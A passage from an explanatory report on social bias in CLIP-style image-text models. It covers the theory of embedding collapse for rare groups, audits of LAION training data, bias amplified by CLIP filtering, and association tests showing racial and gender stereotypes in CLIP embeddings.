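where τ is the inverse of the scale factor. The first part pulls linked groups together and the second pushes all groups apart. How strongly a group is pulled towards each of the others depends on where its links go, and for a small group most of them go outside. Suppose two cars are linked with a probability of 0.5, and a car and a truck with a probability of 0.1. With equal numbers of cars and trucks, five out of six of a car's links go to other cars. With only one car for every hundred trucks, fewer than one in twenty do, and training pulls the cars almost entirely towards the trucks.

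In a simulation with three groups, of which only the first two had links to each other, shrinking the first group from 64 members to 16 and then to 4 raised its cosine similarity with the second from 0.52 to 0.70 and then 0.83. In a numerical solution of the formula with a link probability of 0.4 between the two groups, their embeddings became identical once the first group's share fell below about 1.6%. With a probability of 0.1, they stayed well apart. So a group has to be both scarce and similar to another group for their embeddings to merge. Maity and colleagues mention dogs as a class with no similar group, since dogs were affected least in the CIFAR-10 experiment. This explanation is a little odd, because CIFAR-10 also contains cats.

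The theorem proves only that each group shrinks to a point, and the evidence that different groups merge comes from the numerical solutions. In *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues (2026) have since proved that if the data consist of one very large class and several equally small ones, all the small classes end up at a single point once the imbalance passes a threshold. The small classes merge with each other instead of with a larger neighbour. If the classes were groups of people, the model would distinguish the majority from the minorities but not the minorities from each other. The proof covers the type of loss that CLIP uses but not SigLIP's, and like the work of Maity and colleagues, it assumes encoders that can place any item anywhere.

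### From cars to attorneys

Maity and colleagues looked for the same effect in about 400,000 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. For each occupation, they took the gender with fewer biographies and tested whether its members were closer to people of the same gender in a related job than to colleagues of the other gender. Female attorneys' average distance to female paralegals was 0.94 times their average distance to male attorneys. The ratio was 0.95 both for female surgeons compared with female dentists and for female architects compared with female interior designers.

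These figures are weaker evidence than the car experiment. There was no balanced version of the biographies to compare with, so we don't know how close female attorneys and paralegals would have been with equal numbers of men and women. Biographies of women also share words like "she", which could bring them together regardless of how many there were. The language model had also learned from other text before this training.

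Maity and colleagues then tested whether this closeness causes mistakes, again using CIFAR-10. They trained simple classifiers on the embeddings and used mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step from the part that does not. They compared three set-ups. In the first, both the embedding model and the classifier were trained on balanced data. In the second, the embedding model was trained on few images of cars but the classifier on plenty. In the third, both were trained on few images of cars.

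When both the embedding model and the classifier had seen few cars, the share of cars that the classifier took for trucks rose by 79.8 percentage points compared with the balanced set-up. When only the embedding model had seen few cars, it rose by 6.2 points. The embeddings alone account for about 8% of the extra confusion, and the rest appeared only when the classifier had also seen few cars. The embeddings alone still did noticeable damage, as the share of deer that the classifier got right fell by 15.5 points even when it had seen as many deer as any other class. An existing method that gives extra weight to hard examples during contrastive training raised the ratio for cars and trucks from 0.78 to 0.83 but did not restore the full distance.

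It is hard to say how this would carry over to CLIP. In zero-shot classification, written labels replace the classifier that a developer could otherwise train on balanced data, and CLIP learns to embed those labels from the same image-caption pairs it uses to learn image embeddings. If the data has too few examples of some group, both the image and label embeddings might therefore be affected. However, captions can distinguish groups that look similar, which an altered copy of a picture cannot do.

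With the biographies, closeness did not always come with mistakes. Maity and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's occupations, weighting the data so that men and women counted equally within each one. Despite the 0.94, it did not disproportionately mistake female attorneys for paralegals. They suspect that the classifier uses only the features that help it tell occupations apart. It recognised male and female surgeons about equally often, but when it was wrong, it tended to classify the women as dentists and the men as physicians. Comparing only the accuracy for men and women would not have revealed this difference.

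The paper calls the closeness of embeddings "representation harm" and the classifier's mistakes "allocation harm". In this report's terms, these are intrinsic and extrinsic bias, respectively. They would lead to allocative harm only if, say, a recruiter used the occupation classifier and a surgeon lost an interview as a result.

### How a stereotyped representation leads to unequal decisions

*Fairness in representation* (Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) formalizes that last step. It models stereotyping as a distortion of the data about a group before any decision is made, then works out how the distortion affects the decisions.

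One version is geometric. Each person is a point p in a space of features, and people see the members of a group as more like some well-known member c, the exemplar, than they are:

p′ = (1 − α)p + αc

With α = 0 there is no stereotyping, and with α = 1 everyone in the group looks exactly like the exemplar. Points in the majority group stay where they are. Suppose an employer scores applicants with a linear formula. An applicant from the stereotyped group would score 1.2 without stereotyping, the exemplar scores −0.8, and α is 0.3. The applicant's score becomes 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × (−0.8) = 0.6. If the employer interviews everyone above 0.8, this applicant is rejected, while an equally good applicant from the majority gets an interview. The unfairness comes from the data that go into the formula, even if the formula is correct and applies to everybody equally. Abbasi and colleagues simulated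 this with 2,000 artificial people, using the lowest scorer in the group as the exemplar, and the group's predicted scores fell linearly as α rose. In a similar simulation with an automatic grouping method, stereotyping made the resulting groups more uniform in their social make-up.

The other version is probabilistic and comes from research by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues. People overestimate how common a trait is in a group if it is more common there than elsewhere. In this model, λ is the trait's frequency in the group divided by its frequency among everyone else. Stereotyping multiplies each trait's probability by its λ raised to a power ρ, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If 30% of a group and 20% of other people are good at mathematics, λ is 1.5, and with ρ = 2 people would believe that about 56% of the group are good at it. Abbasi and colleagues exaggerated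 data on Asian applicants in this way and fed it to a simple classifier that chose people for job interviews. The classifier selected more Asian applicants as ρ rose, while the results for everyone else stayed the same.

This version connects to PMI. In the nurse example, λ is the ratio between 18.9% and 2.7%, and its logarithm is the gap of 1.94. An ideal CLIP model stores exactly that gap, whereas stereotyping, as Abbasi and colleagues define it, multiplies the gap by 1 + ρ, apart from a constant. By this standard, an ideal model passes on the associations in its captions without exaggerating them. Any exaggeration must come from the people who wrote the captions, from the shortcomings of real encoders, or from a ranking that turns a small difference into a fixed order.

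Abbasi and colleagues used only artificial data and chose the strength of the stereotyping themselves. Earlier research had tested the probabilistic model on people, but nobody had tested the geometric one that way. Both models treat every member of a group alike, though stereotypes may well affect a celebrity less than a stranger. The researchers could undo the distortion in their simulations, but only by assuming that the groups were essentially the same to begin with.

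## Audits of the training data

The worked examples about nurses and doctors used invented numbers. To get real ones, researchers have to count who appears in hundreds of millions of web images and which words accompany them. They can do this for public datasets, but not for the one used to train the original CLIP, because OpenAI never released it.

### Collecting and filtering the pairs

The public collections start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the web, whose April 2021 version covered 3.1 billion pages. A program searches the pages' code for images with alt text, a description meant for people who use screen readers. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text. Of the images with alt text, 10.9% had uninformative text such as "blank". Some website authors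 write alt text mainly to move their site up in search results.

The compilers then download the pictures and clean the collection, for instance by removing duplicates, tiny images or sexual material. The last step discards most of the pairs. The compilers use one of OpenAI's CLIP models to compute the cosine similarity between each picture and its text, and they drop every pair below a cut-off, which was 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B. LAION-2B is the English part of LAION-5B, for which this step cut about 50 billion pairs to about 5 billion.

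Much less is known about OpenAI's 400 million pairs. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, collected what the company had disclosed beyond its paper. According to the documentation, the pictures came from "crawling a handful of websites" and from existing collections such as YFCC100M, a set of Flickr uploads. One of the dataset's creators added in an online reply that the text was usually a title joined to a description. These details don't let outsiders count, for example, how often the word "criminal" appears beside a Black face. Audits of LAION therefore apply directly to models trained on LAION, but only by analogy to the 2021 CLIP.

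### The first audits of LAION

Birhane and colleagues examined LAION-400M within weeks of its release in 2021. They typed ordinary words such as "Asian", "aunty" and "Latina" into its search portal and got pornographic pictures, some showing rape. The portal ranks pictures with CLIP, so these results reflected both the data and CLIP's own associations. To separate the two, the researchers searched the text directly. Of the 37,769 image-text pairs with "Latina" in the caption, 28.2% also had a word such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or web address. The figure was 34.1% for "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, and 16.4% for "nun".

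These percentages may well be too high. The list of sexual words included "hot", and a plain search for those three letters also finds "photo" and "hotel". LAION's automatic flag rated 79% of the suspect "Desi" pairs as unlikely to be unsafe. Birhane and colleagues took this as evidence that the flag was unreliable, but the word list may partly explain the disagreement. They also didn't run the same count for a word like "man", so we can't tell how much worse these groups fare than others. Still, the pictures clearly show that plenty of pornography had passed the filters.

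*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M with 12.8 million from LAION-2B to see whether the larger dataset was any cleaner. A program estimated how likely each caption was to be hateful, aggressive or directed at a particular target. The share of captions that scored above 50% was 0.298% in the smaller set and 0.344% in the larger one, an increase of 15%. The paper reports a more cautious increase of "nearly 12%", which compares the top of the first confidence interval with the bottom of the second. Since LAION-2B is more than five times as large, the total number of such captions would have risen from about 1.2 million to about 8 million.

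The researchers suggest that LAION's compilers may have used worse parts of Common Crawl the second time, and note that the CLIP cut-off had dropped from 0.3 to 0.28. A later version of the work, *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), adds that removing the pictures flagged as unsafe leaves some hateful captions behind, because the flag depends only on the picture.

Even in the larger set, only about three captions in a thousand count as hateful. But a model can learn most stereotypes without hateful captions. A photograph of a woman captioned "nurse" would pass any test for hateful text. A model learns the associations that the theory predicts from millions of such pairs, each harmless on its own. An audit needs information about who is in the pictures to find these associations.

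### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, set out to label every person in the 375.7 million image-text pairs whose pictures they could still download in September 2022. An object detector drew a box around each person it found. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels become unreliable below that size, which left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures. In a manual check of 200 pictures, the boxes were correct in 82.5%. Another 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% had a person with no box.

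To label gender, they showed 3 million boxes to three chat models that accept pictures. They then trained a SigLIP model on 100,000 of the boxes on which the models agreed, to sort people into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". For race, they searched for captions that named a country or an ethnic group, and kept a box only if all three chat models chose the race that the caption suggested. All three did so for 33.5% of the boxes from the search for Black people but only 2.7% of those from the search for Latino people. They then trained a second SigLIP model on seven racial categories, plus "unclear", with 25,000 boxes each.

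Two people labelled 648 pictures to test the result. Neither ever called someone a woman whom the model had called a man, or the reverse. On race, the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It averaged 0.638 between the model and a human, and was 0.654 between the two humans. The model is thus almost as good as a second human annotator, but if all eight labels were equally common, both values would mean disagreement on roughly 30% of the pictures. Most disagreements were about similar-looking groups, such as white, Latino and Middle Eastern people.

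The labels may also contain some of the associations that the audit was supposed to measure. Girrbach and colleagues noticed that their gender model sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden. The race model was trained to recognize Middle Eastern people partly on pictures with "Iraq" or "Syria" in the caption, so it might apply that label slightly too often to men in combat gear. A check of 648 pictures would reveal a large bias of this kind, but probably not a small one.

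### Who is in the pictures

About 42% of the boxes in LAION-400M show men and 35% show women, with the rest mixed or unclear. The model labelled about 28% of the boxes as showing white people, about four times as many as it labelled Black, the next largest group. More than half the boxes have no racial label because the person is too small, hidden or ambiguous.

The larger LAION-5B has a similar make-up. LAION withdrew it in December 2023, after an audit found images of child sexual abuse in it, and released a cleaned version in 2024. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about a million web addresses from the cleaned version. Fewer than half still led to the right picture, and those pictures contained 79,902 faces large enough to analyse. Two face-analysis programs classified 50 to 60% of the faces as white. In both programs' results, women were overrepresented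 among young adults and underrepresented in middle and old age. The multilingual half of the dataset was slightly more diverse in race and age than the English half, but had an even higher share of men.

The sample is large enough to limit random error to about half a percentage point, but the programs are a much greater source of error. One classified 57 to 61% of the faces as male, and the other more than 70%. A third program, which classifies facial expressions, labeled men as angry more often than women, and women as happy more often than men. It was right only 66% of the time on its own test set, and it may have learned the same stereotype from its training pictures.

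These head counts are a poor guide to what a model will associate with a group, since group size cancels out of an ideal CLIP model's scores. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues similarly warn that imbalances in a dataset "do not map straightforwardly to model bias".

### Crime words

Girrbach and colleagues collected every picture in LAION-400M whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words. They compared each group's share of those pictures with its share of the whole dataset.

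| Perceived group | Change in share beside crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The increases for men and for Middle Eastern people are not directly comparable because the two groups started from very different shares. Men make up slightly more than half of the pictures that show only one gender, so their share could not have doubled even if the pictures with crime captions had included no women. An increase of 57% takes their share above 80%. A small group can triple its share, as Middle Eastern people did, and still appear in only a small part of the pictures.

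A picture labelled Middle Eastern was about 3.9 times (3.06/0.78) as likely as one labelled white to have a crime word in its caption, and a picture labelled Black was about 1.9 times as likely. An ideal CLIP model with a scale of 100 would learn these ratios as differences in cosine similarity of about 0.014 and 0.007. Given a typical crime caption and two pictures, it would match the caption to the picture labelled Middle Eastern rather than the one labelled white with a probability of about 80%, and to the picture labelled Black rather than the one labelled white with a probability of about 66%.

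A caption that contains a crime word does not always accuse someone in the picture of a crime. The list contains "thug" and "terrorist", but also "prosecution", "suspect" and "battery", so some of the people pictured must be lawyers, police officers or victims, and some of the captions are presumably about phone batteries. These differences matter a great deal to a reader but less in contrastive pretraining, because the loss rewards a model for matching the whole picture with the whole caption, regardless of who in the picture did what.

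The tone of captions differs in the same direction. Girrbach and colleagues found that, excluding neutral captions, 33% of captions for men were negative, compared with 21% for women. The figure for Middle Eastern people was 40%, the highest of any racial group. In machine-written descriptions of each person, weapons and the military were among the topics most closely associated with Middle Eastern men, which suggests that war reporting is one source of the pattern.

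### From counts in the data to bias in the model

With these labels Girrbach and colleagues could test the step from data to embedding. They took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", each of which appears at least 100 times in LAION-400M's captions. For each word they computed the share of women among the captioned pictures that show only men or only women. Then they measured how strongly a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M links the word c with women:

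d(c) = [mean cos(c, pictures of women) − mean cos(c, pictures of men)] / standard deviation of cos(c, all these pictures)

The two measures were positively correlated. A linear fit accounted for 71% of the variance in d with test pictures from LAION-400M, and for 64% and 57% with two other sets of pictures. The correlation held across 12 CLIP models. It was weaker for a second list of 356 words, many of them adjectives that captions often apply to things other than people.

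The 71% figure may slightly overstate the support for the theory, because the model could have seen some of those pictures with their captions during training. The lowest figure, 57%, still corresponds to a correlation of 0.75, which is high for a measure as crude as counting words beside pictures.

Girrbach and colleagues repeated the test with two early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, 1.1 and 1.4. They generated 100 pictures per word with each version, kept those showing exactly one person, and counted the women. The share of women in LAION-400M accounted for 64% of the variance for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. This test is less direct because both versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, which the researchers had not labelled but expected to be similar to LAION-400M. Stable Diffusion also processes prompts with a CLIP-style text encoder, so some of the bias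 may have come from the encoder rather than the generator's training pictures.

The paper summarizes these results as the data predicting 60 to 70% of the models' gender bias. This percentage is a share of the variance, which measures only how the words differ from one another, so it is not the share of the bias that the data cause. If a model moved all 2,261 words towards men by the same amount, its bias would grow but the percentage would stay the same. CLIP and Stable Diffusion seem to have a similar overall shift towards men. Words that appear about equally often with men and women in the captions tend to lean towards men in CLIP, and Stable Diffusion still produces mostly pictures of men for many words that appear mostly with women.

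The results are also correlations. A CLIP model starts training with random weights, so its associations with women must come from the data or the training process, but not necessarily from these counts. Captions about nurses also contain "she" and women's names, any of which could produce the association or contribute to it. Testing the effect of the counts would require training the same model twice on data that differ only in how often each word appears with each gender. Developers do something close to this when they rebalance data to try to remove bias.

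Part of the unexplained variance comes from fitting a straight line. In theory, the gap between men and women depends on the logarithm of the odds that a picture with the word shows a woman, which changes faster as that probability nears 0 or 1. Girrbach and colleagues found that CLIP associates words that appear almost only with men more strongly with men than a straight line predicts. But fitting a curve raised the explained variance by only one to three percentage points, so most of the remainder must have other causes. They mainly suspect indirect links. If "toolbox" often appears with "mechanic", and "mechanic" with men, a model may associate toolboxes with men even if no caption connects the two directly. Wrong labels and words with several meanings must also contribute, and training itself may exaggerate some associations.

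The training data predict CLIP's bias much less well within a narrow topic. Almost all of 59 crime words were associated more with men than with women in both the captions and CLIP, but the words most strongly associated with men in the captions were often not the ones most strongly associated with men in CLIP.

The test was inconclusive for race because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who are not white. It therefore could not confirm that the association between Middle Eastern people and crime, the most extreme racial figure in the audit, carried over into the model. Researchers have had to examine CLIP itself to establish that it has racial associations.

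### CLIP as a filter for the next dataset

CLIP's associations can also carry over into a dataset when CLIP is used to filter it. Hong and colleagues studied this with DataComp, a public benchmark for methods of building datasets. They took 12.8 million of its unfiltered image-text pairs, used OpenAI's CLIP in the usual way to keep the 30% with the highest cosine similarity between image and text, and compared how often different kinds of pairs passed the filter.

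Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other words for social groups. English captions passed 48% of the time, more than those in any other language, which is unsurprising for a model trained on English. Pairs from non-Western countries sometimes passed less often even when the text was in English, but the gap was smaller. Captions with "technology", "career" or "person" passed more often if they also mentioned a man, while those with "queen" or "girl" passed more often if they also mentioned a woman.

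For the pictures, Hong and colleagues used an Amazon program to estimate gender and age in about 11,000 pictures with a single face. Before filtering, 42.1% more of the pictures showed men than women. Afterwards, 63.9% more did, which means that men's share rose from about 59% to about 62%. Filtering reduced pictures of older women and boys the most, and both were already scarcer than pictures of older men and girls. Hong and colleagues call this pattern, in which a filter removes more of what was already rare, "exclusion amplification".

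The filter did not favour white people, although they were a clear majority both before and after filtering. Hong and colleagues grouped the faces by race, using how close their CLIP embeddings were to those of faces from the Chicago Face Database. Pictures in the Black group passed the filter most often, followed by those in the Latino, white and Asian groups.

These differences don't prove that CLIP rejects a picture because of who is in it. Some groups may appear more often on websites with poorly written alt text, and even an unbiased filter would then discard more of their pictures. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and don't draw a conclusion about the cause.

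In their 2021 audit, Birhane and colleagues gave CLIP a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions. The caption that called her an astronaut got a cosine similarity of 0.28, and the one that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit got 0.31. With LAION-400M's cut-off of 0.3, only the second would have entered the dataset. The result is striking, but the comparison is poor because the housewife caption also mentions the smile and the orange suit, both of which are in the picture. A fair comparison would have changed only the word "astronaut" to "housewife".

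If CLIP prefers pairs that match its associations, the next model will learn those associations from a more one-sided dataset. Suppose that captions with "engineer" pass the filter 35% of the time when the picture shows a man and 28% when it shows a woman, while all other captions pass equally often for both. The ratio of men to women among the engineers is then 1.25 times as high in the filtered data as in the raw data. For an ideal model, the gap between men and women on the word "engineer" grows by ln 1.25, or about 0.22, which is 0.002 in cosine similarity. One round of filtering would therefore have little effect. But the new model may be used to filter another dataset, and a comparison of 131 CLIP-type models has linked this kind of filtering with stronger bias in the embeddings.

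### Whether the data merely mirror the world

A common reply to these audits is that the web shows the world as it is. On this view, most pictures of engineers show men because most engineers are men, and a model that learns this has learned a fact. The reply is partly right. Men commit most crimes almost everywhere, which probably explains much of why they appear alongside crime words more often than women do.

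LAION-400M does not represent the world's population proportionally. Girrbach and colleagues found 1.71 million captions that name France and 1.59 million that name India, which has about twenty times as many people. Countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia are also underrepresented relative to their populations. Women are half of humanity but only about 45% of the people in the dataset to whom the model assigned a gender. These numbers reflect who puts pictures online, and in which language, more than the makeup of the world's population.

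Before anyone had labelled LAION, researchers compared how image generators depicted jobs with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. If women make up a smaller share of the engineers a generator draws than of those in the workforce, the generator isn't simply reflecting the workforce. But the comparison can't show whether the distortion arose in the choice of what to photograph, the captions, the filter or the generator's own training. Guilbeault and colleagues, whose research supplied the 2,261 words, looked at an earlier stage. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), they found that women were more underrepresented in online images than in US census data. This is evidence that online images don't simply reflect society, at least those that a search engine returns.

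Researchers can't assume that result holds for LAION, whose pictures come from online shops, blogs and stock-photo agencies. With the new labels, a researcher could compare the workforce in each occupation with the captions, and the captions with the model. Girrbach and colleagues made only the second comparison. The first would also require choosing whose workforce to use, since the share of women among doctors or engineers varies a great deal between countries. A picture with "nurse" in its caption may also not show a nurse at all, for example if it advertises a costume.

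A model whose proportions match labour statistics perfectly can still mislabel a woman doctor as a nurse.

Hong and colleagues have a different objection to the idea that the data mirror the world. They argue that blaming the state of the world makes filtering look passive and relieves the people who do it of responsibility. LAION discarded about nine in ten of the image-text pairs it had collected for LAION-5B. LAION and DataComp judged their filters by how well the resulting models did on tests such as ImageNet. They could also have checked who was left in the data.

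## Association tests on the embeddings

Girrbach and colleagues could not determine whether CLIP has learned the racial associations in its training data. Other researchers have looked for these associations in the embeddings, using a test adapted from psychology.

### From reaction times to cosines

Association tests on embeddings are modeled on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and two other psychologists published in 1998. In the IAT, people sort words or pictures as fast as they can using two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. Another round swaps the pairing, and most people slow down. Psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of how strongly someone associates two ideas. When white and Black faces replace the flowers and insects, even people who report no racial bias tend to be faster when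 white faces share a key with pleasant words. Psychologists still disagree about how well a person's score predicts their behavior.

In 2017 the computer scientist Aylin Caliskan and two colleagues designed an equivalent of the IAT for word embeddings. Embeddings have no reaction times, so the Word Embedding Association Test compares cosine similarities instead. It reproduced a range of IAT results in embeddings trained on web text. Associations like these can also surface in products. In *Artificial Intelligence, Bias, and Ethics*, Caliskan reports that ChatGPT translated two Turkish sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

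Later versions of the test put the words into bland sentences such as "This is the word love", or replaced them with pictures. Because CLIP places images and text in the same space, researchers could also compare pictures directly with words. In *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) checked such comparisons against human judgment. They took 900 photographs that people had rated for pleasantness and measured how much closer each was in CLIP to 25 pleasant words than to 25 unpleasant ones. The results agreed well with the human ratings (correlation 0.77). But the photographs ranged from war and sickness to family and nature, so the agreement may not hold for portraits, which differ from each other far less.

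### The effect size

A full test has two groups of photographs, X and Y, and two sets of words, A and B. Each photograph w gets a score, which is its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with the words in B:

s(w) = mean cos(w, A) − mean cos(w, B)

The effect size d then compares the two groups:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the photographs

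In the simplest case there is only one word, such as "nurse", and the score is the cosine with that word. Suppose the cosines are 0.24, 0.25 and 0.26 for three women and 0.21, 0.22 and 0.23 for three men. The averages are 0.25 and 0.22, so the gap is 0.03. The standard deviation of all six numbers is 0.0187, so d is 0.03/0.0187, or about 1.6. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

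The effect is large because every woman scores above every man. If the scores were much closer together, with 0.249, 0.250 and 0.251 for the women and 0.246, 0.247 and 0.248 for the men, d would still be 1.6. But suppose CLIP, with its scale of 100, had to match the caption "nurse" to one of two photographs, one with the women's average score and one with the men's. It would choose the woman with a probability of 95% under the original scores and 57% under the closer ones. The effect size measures how consistently a model separates two groups, but not how much the separation matters when somebody uses the model.

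Studies also differ in which spread they divide by. The formula above uses the spread of all the photographs together, which includes the gap between the groups, so d cannot exceed 2 when the groups are the same size. Some studies instead use the average spread within each group. In the nurse example that is 0.01, and the same six cosines give a d of 3.

Small samples are also a problem. There are 20 ways to divide six photographs into two groups of three, and one of them puts the three highest scores in the women's group, so chance alone would produce a result this extreme one time in 20.

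### Who counts as American

The first studies to use this method on CLIP appeared in 2022. They tested the smaller of OpenAI's popular 2021 models, which then accounted for over 98% of CLIP downloads from the main public library. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, started from a finding by psychologists Thierry Devos and Mahzarin Banaji that Americans who say all ethnic groups deserve equal treatment still pair American symbols more easily with white faces than with Asian ones.

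Wolfe and Caliskan used photographs from the Chicago Face Database, whose 597 volunteers all came from the United States. Everyone in the photographs wears the same grey T-shirt and faces the camera with a neutral expression against a white background. One test compared words such as "we", "our" and "familiar" with words such as "they", "other" and "there". Each of the other tests used a single phrase, such as "a photo of someone who is patriotic". Positive numbers in the table mean that the words were closer to white faces.

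| Words tested in CLIP | White vs. Asian | White vs. Black | White vs. Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We" words rather than "they" words | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
| Patriotic | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| An immigrant to America | −1.19 | −0.22 | −1.41 |
| Treats people of all races equally | −1.31 | −1.96 | −0.37 |

The strongest evidence concerns immigration. CLIP and two other image-text models, BLIP and SLIP, all placed "immigrant" much closer to Asian and Latino faces than to white ones, with effects between −1.03 and −1.71. The evidence from "we" and "they" is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. CLIP showed no difference between white and Black faces on these words, and SLIP placed the "we" words closer to Latino faces than to white ones. SLIP also reversed the result on treating people equally, with effects of 0.84 and 1.05 in favour of white faces over Asian and Black ones. SLIP was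 trained on only 15 million pairs, all from Flickr, which may explain the difference.

Some of CLIP's associations between race and place match actual demographics. Wolfe and Caliskan ranked the faces by their closeness to "a photo of someone who lives in the state of …" and counted the top-ranked faces of each race for each state. These counts explained 74% of the variance in the states' actual racial make-up, although they included too many Asian and Black faces overall. The share of Black faces also correlated with the average racial bias of a state's white residents on the IAT (0.64), slightly more strongly than the census share of Black residents did (0.60). Wolfe and Caliskan interpret this as a link between white people's bias and the threat to their status as the typical residents of a state. With only 50 states and the District of Columbia, the difference between 0.60 and 0.64 is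 too small to support that interpretation.

The study also tested the models' outputs. A version of BLIP that answers questions about pictures labelled 97% of the white volunteers as American, but only 3% of the Asian volunteers. An image generator that used CLIP to steer portraits towards "an American person" brightened Black volunteers' foreheads by 35%, white volunteers' by 16% and Asian volunteers' by 13%. Because white volunteers' foreheads also became brighter, and by more than Asian volunteers', race can explain only part of the brightening. Darker skin also leaves more room for brightening, which may account for some of the larger change among Black volunteers.

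### White as the default

If captions mention race mainly when someone isn't white, a model might treat white people as simply "people". Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, tested whether CLIP does this, using 86,744 FairFace photographs. They had CLIP rank labels that named a race, such as "a photo of a Black person", along with the plain label "a photo of a person". The plain label ranked first for 47.9% of white faces, under 17% of Middle Eastern faces, and 5% or less of the faces in each of the other five groups.

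Gender and age showed a similar pattern. The plain label scored higher than both gender labels for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. It scored higher than the age labels for more than half of people in their thirties, but for only 6.7% of those over 70. Women also tended to get an age label at a younger age than men did. Among people in their fifties, 25.3% of women got the plain label, compared with 47.4% of men.

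The theory of contrastive training suggests a fairly mundane explanation. Suppose that 60% of the people in the training data are white and 15% are Black, that captions apply each racial word only to the right group, and that they use "person" equally for everyone. "White person" then accompanies white faces 1.7 times as often as chance would predict (1/0.60), and "Black person" accompanies Black faces 6.7 times as often (1/0.15). In an ideal model with a logit scale of 100, the cosine similarity to a white face would be only 0.005 higher for "white person" than for "person", while the similarity to a Black face would be 0.019 higher for "Black person" than for "person". A small error is therefore enough to make "person" the closer match for the white face.

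The rate at which people mention race cancels out of this calculation, so the plain label could score well on white faces just because there are so many of them. Reporting bias probably matters too in a real model, because "white person" appears too rarely in the training data for the model to learn it well. Either way, a program that tags photographs with CLIP could name the race of nearly everyone except white people.

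Wolfe and Caliskan also measured how similar the embeddings within each group are by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of photographs. The average was 0.573 for white people and 0.626 for Indian people. It was 0.566 for men and 0.592 for women. For people over 70, it was 0.712 for Black women and 0.613 for white men. They interpret a higher average to mean that the model gives more weight to what the members of a group have in common. It could equally mean that FairFace's pictures of that group are more alike in background or lighting.

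### Faces between two groups

Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan tested CLIP for hypodescent, the habit of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the group with lower status. One example is the "one-drop rule" in the United States, which assigned people with any Black ancestry to the Black population. The researchers used an image generator to turn portraits of Asian, Black and Latino people from the Chicago Face Database into portraits of white people of the same gender, in steps of 5%. They made 1,000 series of 21 pictures for each of the six combinations of starting group and gender, then checked whether CLIP placed each picture closer to the label for the starting group or to "a photo of a White person".

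| Share of halfway faces closer to the label of the group that isn't white | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian and white | 89.1% | 47.2% |
| Latino and white | 75.8% | 45.2% |
| Black and white | 69.7% | 53.8% |

The pattern is clear among women, where more than half of the Asian-white faces were still closer to "Asian" when they were three-quarters white. It is very weak among men and appears only for the Black-white faces. Earlier experiments on people had found stronger hypodescent for men. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that people write more about women's looks in web captions, which might make CLIP more sensitive to features that people associate with race.

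I would be cautious about calling this a one-drop rule.

The cosine with the "White" label hardly changed over a series, while the cosine with the other label fell steadily as the face became whiter. Which label scored higher at the halfway point therefore depended on the overall level of the "White" cosine, which a different wording could raise or lower. The researchers acknowledge that other labels may give other results. When they added "mixed race" to the labels for the Black-white men, it had the highest average score in the middle of the series. The halfway point is also a midpoint between two sets of numbers inside the image generator, so the face there may not look halfway to a person.

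Among the same faces, the closer a Black-white face was to the label "Black", the closer it tended to be to unpleasant words such as "murder" and "filth", with a correlation of 0.48 for men and 0.41 for women. For Asian-white faces the correlation was negative (−0.43 for men and −0.22 for women), and for Latino-white faces it was close to zero. So this version of CLIP seems to have learned the association between Black people and unpleasantness measured in humans by the IAT, but not a general preference for white faces.

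### Objectification and first impressions

Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, extended the method to nine CLIP-type models. In psychology, objectification means treating a woman as a body and disregarding her feelings. The researchers compared standard photographs of women who showed the same emotions either fully or partly clothed. The models placed the fully clothed women closer to words for the emotion, with effect sizes above 0.8 for anger and 0.5 for sadness. This fits the psychological account, but caption writers may also mention emotion less often when they can describe a partly clothed body instead. Testing photographs of men in the same states of dress would help distinguish the two explanations.

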